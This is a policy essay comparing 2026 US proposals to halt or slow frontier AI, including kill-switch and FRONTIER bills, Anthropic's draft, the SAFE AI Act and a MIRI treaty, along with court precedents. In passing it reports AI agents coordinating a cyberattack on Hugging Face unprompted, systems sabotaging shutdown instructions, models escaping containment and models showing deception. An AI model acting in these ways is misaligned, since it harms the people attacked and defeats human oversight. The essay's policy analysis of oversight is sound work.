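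An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would assign the testing to a department with much more computing power. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. The department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. If it tested models on its own machines, it would hold the weights and have the means to run them.

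The bill also appears to require the department to study nationalisation as one option for when superintelligence seems likely. If so, it is the only proposal here that raises the possibility of the government operating AI. The bill would only require a study, and Congress would have to pass another law before the department could take over a company.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026) compared the bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

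Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model. It would need to make a detailed case that the model posed a risk, separate from anything an outside evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The department's petition would presumably describe that harm at length, but a judge who must weigh the harm from blocking a model and need not weigh the harm from leaving it available could easily lean towards the developer.

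The draft makes sense as a reaction to the events of June, because it would have required Lutnick to show a judge his evidence before cutting off Fable 5. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, he would probably have lost. As a general rule, though, the procedure would be slow. If the FAA had needed to persuade a judge before grounding the 737 MAX, the aircraft would have kept flying until the judge ruled. Hashim thinks the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law.

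A bill could let officials impose a short halt immediately, which would lapse unless a judge extended it. This would be a compromise between requiring a judge to act first and letting a judge act only after the Secretary has finished. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the July FRONTIER Act includes such a provision.

Critics also saw Anthropic's draft as a company writing its own rules. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require evaluators to obtain a licence, which they could lose if they approved unsafe models. Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because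 of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules, because the draft gives federal agencies no power to do so.

In Anthropic's favour, Hashim found its draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies and on models that escape containment. Developers also know things about their systems that legislators need to know. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 30 November, Amodei published a new outline that included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The company may have been responding to public criticism, or it may have intended a second proposal all along.

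The proposals differ most in who has to be convinced and in what would allow a stopped model to run again. A dash marks a point that press accounts of a proposal leave unclear.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | What it can stop | Review | Restart conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | A running system | Reconsideration by the Secretary; appeals court in Washington | None stated |
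| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use | Department hearing; federal court, but only after a final order | Criteria stated in the order, or the danger has passed; orders also lapse after 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | None needed, as release requires approval | Release | – | Approval |
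| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | None needed, as every covered model gets a review | Release | – | Developer follows the recommendations, or the government misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition | The court finds that the model poses a risk | A dangerous model | The court decides without deference to officials | – |

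### Misuse, false reassurance and high thresholds

Opponents of a halting power can cite what happened in June as evidence of how officials would use it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a Secretary who wanted to punish a developer would only need to find that one of its models had pursued an unintended goal, and would never have to lift the halt order.

Bullock's reasonable reply, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), is that legislation should replace the improvised powers that officials now use without due process. A statute can make misuse harder if it requires written reasons, sets an end date and closes off other routes. This argument supports the FRONTIER Act, which does much of this, far more than the Kill Switch Act, which does little. Bullock was writing about the Great American AI Act, the larger draft from which the FRONTIER Act came. He called it the best federal framework for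 frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan's revision would answer much of that complaint.

A halting power could also make people feel safer than they are. DW points out that the Kill Switch Act would still rely on the cooperation of private, profit-seeking companies. The bill's first trigger is a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, but the remedy is for the Secretary to tell the company to shut it down. That might work, since a company can cut the power to its servers even if its software controls fail. But the bill does not expressly require companies to rehearse a shutdown or prove in advance that their controls work, and Homeland Security verifies the controls only after an emergency order. Regular drills would give the public more reason to trust that a shutdown would work.

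Others think the thresholds are too high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post that praised how quickly the FRONTIER Act appeared, objected that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on very large events. The bill would have been hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in because nobody reported 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have had to show that the same agents might soon do something much worse.

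The FRONTIER Act's threshold is based on risk, so officials can act before anyone dies. Its high threshold also protects developers from a Secretary who wants to punish them for something minor. This seems right for an emergency power that can stop a company's work for 45 days before a court can review it, but the same threshold would be a poor one for milder measures, such as requiring a company to repair its test environments.

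The compute threshold is harder to defend. The July text applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the emergency power will not cover those models. The Kill Switch Act handles this better because officials must revisit its definitions every year.

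### Prospects in the new Congress

The bills are at different stages, and none is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Science committee and its Energy and Commerce committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties. Trahan then changed it, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December.

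Lieu plans to keep pushing the Kill Switch Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only at the start of December. The American AI Security Act is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has not become law.

The Senate compromise looks less promising than it did. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce an AI safety bill, apparently this one, the following week. In December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, and it was not among them. The three were the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The Senate draft's main offer to companies was that it would override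 stronger state laws, and none of these three would do that. Anthropic's October draft also remains a proposal, and Amodei's later outline has partly superseded it.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so without the president's signature they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

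The administration continues to set terms for AI companies without a law from Congress. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a largely voluntary accord with Trump that included internal and external safety audits. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

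## Proposals to slow development before AGI

In November 2026 Anthropic announced two holds on its own work. It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at spotting misuse, and it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so the second hold delays the creation of a stronger model. Neither American nor EU law currently lets a regulator order such a delay.

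Blocking a model's release would slow AI progress much less than pausing development. The developer could still use the model internally to help build its successor, and models now do a lot of the work of building other models. Claude, for example, writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. The developer would lose revenue that pays for chips and staff, which would slow it somewhat, but a developer with patient investors could continue for a long time.

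Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, made a similar distinction in September. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects against misuse by customers, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running those agents itself.

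### The companies' plan

Employees of frontier AI companies called for a slower pace of development in a non-binding statement in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the same call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. Amodei thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

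Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
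3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step is meant to make the others verifiable, since a promise to go slowly means little if nobody outside can check what the company is doing. The second may need government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

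Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development, but his only specific commitment was that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's statement nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan.

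Six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, on terms similar to employees', according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could settle how much evaluators may see, a decision that voluntary arrangements leave to the company.

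At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block training and internal use as well as release if the risk was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model. They would also have to admit evaluators, submit to outside testing and meet safety thresholds before making models more capable.

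The remaining principle is a speed limit. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows a self-accelerating process enough for people to study each model before it helps build another.

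Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds of self-improvement a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14-day rule allows 26. The wait therefore matters most if AI makes each round very quick. It does not limit how much better each new model is than the last, and a company could keep using older models for research during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

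Bullock praised the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its ideas. He pointed out that the only federal bill the company had promoted, its October draft, contained almost none of them. If Amodei is serious, Anthropic can easily show it by supporting one of the stronger bills already available.

### The SAFE AI Act, a ban and an accord

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes closest to Amodei's outline. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Hashim and colleagues called it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and recursive self-improvement.

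The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. CAISI, the department's testing body, could require each company to set and keep to limits on how quickly its models improve or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

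How much this would slow companies depends on who sets the bounds. If each company proposes its own, CAISI needs the power to reject a bound that is too generous and enough knowledge to recognise one. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises civil penalties for violations, so a bound would at least have legal force.

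The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence established safeguards (Kyler, 2026, *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*). Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes rather than ease off the accelerator.

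The length of the temporary pause would depend on how quickly the government created a department and the department wrote its rules. Lowenstein would probably have welcomed delays. A president who opposed the pause could also end it early by appointing officials willing to approve weak safeguards. The permanent ban would remain, so the definition of superintelligence is very important.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord does not directly slow AI development. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of protection: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board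 to oversee the other three. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that, under the accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The White House task force's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors puts some pressure on companies, especially those that remember Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. An auditor under the accord could still find that a company was moving dangerously fast, but would have no power to slow it down.

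California may act before Congress does. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and put every major AI company under continuing independent evaluation. The state could also cap how much computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

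| Proposal | What it would slow or stop | Legal force | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' July statement | Development generally | None | Nobody |
| Amodei's September plan | Growth in capabilities | None, beyond each company's promise | Evaluators could report a breach |
| White House Accord | Nothing directly | None | Company boards, with help from auditors |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal use, release and the rate of growth | Binding if Congress passes it | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
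| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development for a time, and superintelligence permanently | Binding if Congress passes it | Federal government, with safeguards from a new department |
| California's recommendations | AI-run AI research, and dangerous models in an emergency | Binding if the legislature acts | State of California |

The SAFE AI Act would slow development more reliably than Amodei's voluntary plan. But it would also weaken Tamgen's premise that regulators couldn't do anything with an AI system, since government evaluators who work inside a laboratory learn how to run its models. Lawmakers could keep that knowledge further from officials by using outside evaluators, but they would then have to accept evaluators who may be too close to the companies. Hot Air objects that many outside evaluators would come from an AI safety movement with financial and personal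 ties to Anthropic.

### What a worldwide halt would need

A halt in one American state or one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. In 2025, researchers at MIRI, an AI alignment group, proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. They accepted that this would be costly for industry and financial markets, but thought that racing to build it was more dangerous.

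The agreement begins with chip controls much like those in *The Closing Window*. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and check that nobody secretly exceeded a limit on the computing used in any training run.

If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a rule about large training runs would no longer cover it. MIRI's researchers therefore wanted the agreement to also prohibit some research, including work that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, because a government can inspect a building full of processors fairly easily, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and on a laptop.

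*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation from its international agency would be assumed to be trying to create superintelligence, even if they claimed harmless intentions. Inspectors would not have to prove what a half-trained model was for, and a researcher who misjudged a limit in good faith would be treated the same as a secret weapons project.

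Halting development in this way doesn't require anyone to seize a model. But if the agency's inspectors could examine every large data centre, a government that influenced the agency would know where the most valuable systems were.

### Why compute thresholds may miss their target

Many bills identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Legislators like such thresholds because a developer can calculate the amount of computing before training finishes, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do.

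In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that make 10<sup>26</sup> look like a poor choice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that better methods, rather than more computing, had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

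A law with this threshold would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on outsiders' estimates might have thought the law covered these models. Only the developer knows the real figure, and it could misreport that figure or keep it just under the limit.

A lower threshold would help for a while, but it would cover more companies and need regular revision as methods improved. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Biometric Update also reports that developers above the threshold would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request. The threshold would therefore determine whose weights officials could demand, as well as whose models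 they tested.

Controls on computing can still be useful. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out new methods. A cap on a laboratory's total computing, or on the share it gives to AI researchers, as California is considering, could slow the search for better methods, but a cap on each training run would still let a company run thousands of smaller experiments.

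Regulators could also measure the models themselves. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later stages of training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower score is better. The score is hard to dispute and takes little computation. But a company can improve a model a great deal after pretraining, for example by teaching it to use tools, and the base model's score would not reflect that progress.

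### Eighteen months and five doublings

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives some idea of how much models could improve in that time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

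The calculation is short:

18 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling = 5 doublings

2<sup>5</sup> = 32

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, or three to four days of full-time work. If the trend held, a 32-fold rise would take that to 864 hours, or about five months. An agency that designed its rules around today's models would first apply them to models with that longer horizon.

The trend may not hold. Time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling on average about every 4.2 months, although METR used new and harder tasks for the later figure. At that slower pace, they would rise roughly 19-fold in 18 months. A longer time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean that a model is 19 or 32 times more dangerous, or that it is equally good at other work.

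Politics could add much more delay than the uncertainty about the trend does. If Congress passed the bill at the end of June 2027, most of its measures would start at the end of 2028, about 25 months after METR's report. At the current rate, that is enough time for seven doublings, a 128-fold rise.

Some delay is sensible, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards before it could judge models. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, which reduces the danger. But officials would then have their most drastic power a year and a half before the less drastic ones. Congress could set an earlier start date for measures that need little preparation, such as a fixed waiting period before a new model may be used to help build its successor.

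### Foreign rivals and secret violations

Critics of a slowdown most often point to China. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he called his company's own six-week delay "very substantial". He hopes a slowdown could gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Unless China also slows or falls further behind, the United States would lose its lead before gaining that much time.

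Amodei proposes widening the US lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. thezvi thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei suggests, because a country that can copy American models might not be able to push the frontier much further. If so, China would narrow the gap during a slowdown but might not overtake the US.

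However, trying to widen the gap makes an agreement harder. According to Alberto, Chinese president Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have agreed on a smaller step, a hotline for reporting incidents, which could reduce misunderstandings in an emergency without requiring either side to give up any progress.

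According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, a Bulgarian newspaper report on the September essay, Amodei ranked forms of international cooperation by difficulty. The easiest were banning clearly dangerous uses and testing models jointly before release, followed by limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought a broad slowdown or pause was unlikely in the near future because countries could not easily verify that others were complying.

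This objection is strong against a treaty but much weaker against a domestic law. American officials could inspect data centres, question employees under oath and place evaluators in the few companies at the frontier. A foreign government would allow them far less access. Even at home, some limits are easier to check than others. An inspector who finds an undeclared cluster of chips has found a violation, but one who suspects that an AI agent secretly did a researcher's work may have to examine months of records. A worldwide cap on large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a worldwide limit on the speed of development, even though the cap would demand more of each country.

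### Slowing down too early

A slowdown could also come too early. If the most careful companies slow down now, rivals may catch up, leaving the careful companies less time for safety research when AGI is close and such research is most useful. On this view, a developer should keep its lead for now and use it to slow down near AGI.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models show enough agency and deception for researchers to use extra time well.

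The cyberattack on Hugging Face supports him, since a group of agents coordinated it without anyone asking them to. Saving a lead is also difficult, because rivals may close the gap anyway, and a company that waits for the perfect moment to slow down has to recognise it while its competitors are speeding up. Still, the objection is a good reason to exempt safety work from limits on development, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait. Someone would then have to decide which research counts as safety work, and companies would have an incentive to define it broadly.

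Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so judging models one at a time could give companies official approval to continue dangerous development. Their objection applies most to the SAFE AI Act's testing and Amodei's safety thresholds. It applies less to waiting periods and limits on computing, which require officials only to count days or chips.

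Other critics distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Freedom Bunker reported his verdict as "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. This repeats Aiyen's custodian objection. Tamgen's answer works fairly well for a fixed waiting period, because an official who can only make a company wait gets no model to misuse. It works less well if an agency can extend the wait at its discretion, because a company may offer concessions to shorten it.

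### A president opposed to slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed robust regulation, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

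A federal slowdown before January 2029 would therefore need either Trump to change his mind or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Neither is impossible. Trump's accord allows for later legislation, and one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But as of mid-September the superintelligence ban had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor.

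California can pass a law without the president's signature. Wiblin argues that AI companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within a few months, and that Congress is unlikely to override the state's rules soon. He acknowledges that companies might challenge a law in court. If a judge suspended it for a year, the law would take effect too late on the timetable that worries him most.

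### Whether "before AGI" is still a usable line

Tamgen treated the time before AGI as a separate period when the issue was slowing down, not custody. That requires some agreement about what AGI is. The usual definition, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, leaves open which people and how much work counts as nearly all. Sanders and Casar would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test for. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so a ban on superintelligence would need a careful definition.

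Progress has also been uneven. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, but Amodei says it cannot yet build its own successor without people. A regulator trying to identify when AI matches human ability might find that AI did so years ago in mathematics but still cannot run a laboratory as well as people can.

Forecasts differ by more than a decade. Wiblin cites evidence that AI might begin to do essentially all the work of developing its successors as early as summer 2027. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation, and a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start too late if Wiblin's date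 is right. If Erdil's median is right, a strict slowdown beginning now could delay medicines and other benefits for many years before the danger it was meant to prevent.

Regulators could avoid arguing over whether AGI has arrived by using triggers they can observe. One is the share of AI research that AI does without people, which directly affects how fast later models will arrive. Another is the ability to break into well-defended computers, which could reach a dangerous level long before models match people at everything else. Rules based on these triggers would also let officials keep their powers after AGI arrived, unless the law set an expiry date.

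## The 2010 drilling moratorium, and what courts require of an industry-wide halt

No American court has ruled on an order to stop all frontier AI training, because no official has issued one. The closest precedent comes from the oil industry. On 28 May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Five weeks earlier, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig had killed 11 workers and left a well gushing oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A judge blocked the suspension within a month, but Salazar replaced it with another that had the same effect.

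### One blowout and 33 wells

President Obama had given Salazar 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed. The report recommended a six-month moratorium on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs, and an immediate halt to work on the 33 permitted wells such rigs were then drilling in the Gulf. Salazar's order the next day covered water deeper than 500 feet, where companies held about 4,500 active leases.

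The companies kept their rigs but could not drill new deepwater wells with them. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, estimated that the Gulf states would lose about $2.1 billion in output and more than 8,000 jobs because of the moratorium. A September 2010 report by several federal agencies estimated a temporary loss of at most 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast.

Hornbeck Offshore, which runs vessels that support deepwater exploration, sued on 7 June along with about 40 other companies. They argued that Salazar had not justified the order properly, and that a six-month halt to all drilling exceeded the powers Congress had given him. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman accepted the first argument and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. He never ruled on whether the halt exceeded Salazar's powers.

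The first argument relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". An agency has to show how its evidence led to its decision. Feldman found no rational connection between one blowout and treating every other deepwater operator in the Gulf as culpable.

Salazar's report was also weak evidence for a moratorium. The appeals court's later opinion, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), recounts that the six-month recommendation appeared in the report's summary but not in its body. The report claimed that seven experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the moratorium. An inspector general found that White House officials had inappropriately changed the report after the peer review.

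Feldman's objection has a reasonable answer. When Salazar issued the order, oil was still pouring from the well and investigators had only begun to work out why. An agency that doesn't know why one rig failed cannot tell which others have the same fault. That uncertainty could justify a short industry-wide halt, if the agency gives it as the reason and narrows the halt as it learns more.

### A second order to the same effect

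Salazar announced on the day of the injunction that he would issue a new order. Interior told its employees not to enforce the old one and told the operators of the 33 wells that it had no legal effect for the time being. But six days later, at a meeting in Washington, someone asked whether drilling could resume. An oil executive who was there said an assistant secretary replied that Interior intended to issue a second moratorium. The executive took this to mean that companies should not spend money on restarting.

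The second order, issued on 12 July, had the same scope and substance as the first but gave a fuller explanation and much more supporting evidence. Salazar lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks before it was due to expire. The two orders spanned 137 days. The injunction interrupted them for only 20 days, and companies had little reason to restart drilling in that time.

In 2011 Feldman held Interior in contempt of court. He wrote that each step the government took after the injunction "showcases its defiance", according to Courthouse News. He later awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The appeals court reversed both decisions by two votes to one. Southwick agreed that Interior had been intent on restoring the moratorium from the moment Feldman blocked it. But contempt requires violating a definite and specific order, and Feldman had only forbidden Interior to enforce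 the May moratorium, not to issue a new one, even if it was identical.

Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the decision might encourage litigants to find creative ways around court orders. A post on the law blog Legal Planet, *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), had defended an earlier version of the majority's opinion and accused Elrod of lacking respect for the executive branch. The majority was probably right about contempt, since it would be unfair to punish an agency for breaking a rule the judge never wrote down, but Elrod was right that the companies had won their case and still could not drill.

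Southwick added that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had ruled that Salazar lacked the power to impose the moratorium. An agency that gives poor reasons can try again with better ones, but it has to ask Congress for any power it lacks.

The moratorium supports Tamgen's assumption that regulators can slow an industry down, since Interior kept the rigs idle even after losing in court. It also gives less reason to rely on judges to restrain a hostile official. Salazar replaced his order within three weeks, and a company that has just won an injunction may not risk an expensive restart if it expects another halt.

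### Why the 737 MAX grounding was easier to defend

The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, more than four times as long as the drilling moratorium, but it would have been much easier to defend in court.

Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, off Indonesia and in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash, once satellite data and wreckage suggested similarities between the two flights. Airlines could keep flying their other types of aircraft. The FAA's evidence was as preliminary as Salazar's, but it concerned the design that the FAA grounded, whereas Salazar stopped work on 33 wells based on evidence about one.

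The FAA also told airlines how the grounding would end. In August 2020 it published a proposed list of corrections and invited public comment. The final requirements included new flight-control software, changes to wiring and cockpit displays, and pilot training. An airline that met them could fly the planes again, whereas Salazar's May order gave drilling companies no similar way to resume drilling, even if they had excellent safety records. Judges will probably accept a long halt more readily if the affected companies know how to end it.

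No court seriously tested the grounding, partly because Boeing itself recommended suspending the fleet. The FAA acted only after China and the European Union had grounded the aircraft. Waiting for evidence of a shared fault makes an order easier to defend, but more people may die in the meantime.

Lutnick's June 2026 order against Anthropic resembled the grounding in its narrow scope, but the drilling moratorium in its weak reasoning.

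### What a pause on all frontier training would need

If a federal agency ordered every frontier developer to stop training, the companies would probably challenge its authority first. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier AI in general.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2022 in *West Virginia v. EPA*, ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general power over power-plant emissions to make the industry shift from coal to other sources of energy. In 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that used an old law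 to pause AI training would therefore probably lose in court.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests. Mark and Scher consider the Act a poor basis for restrictions, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. An agency might use it to put government orders for computing power ahead of private ones, but stopping private training would be much harder to justify. A statute would have to make clear that an agency could halt development, though it would not have to list every measure the agency could take. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does this by expressly allowing the Commerce Secretary to suspend development.

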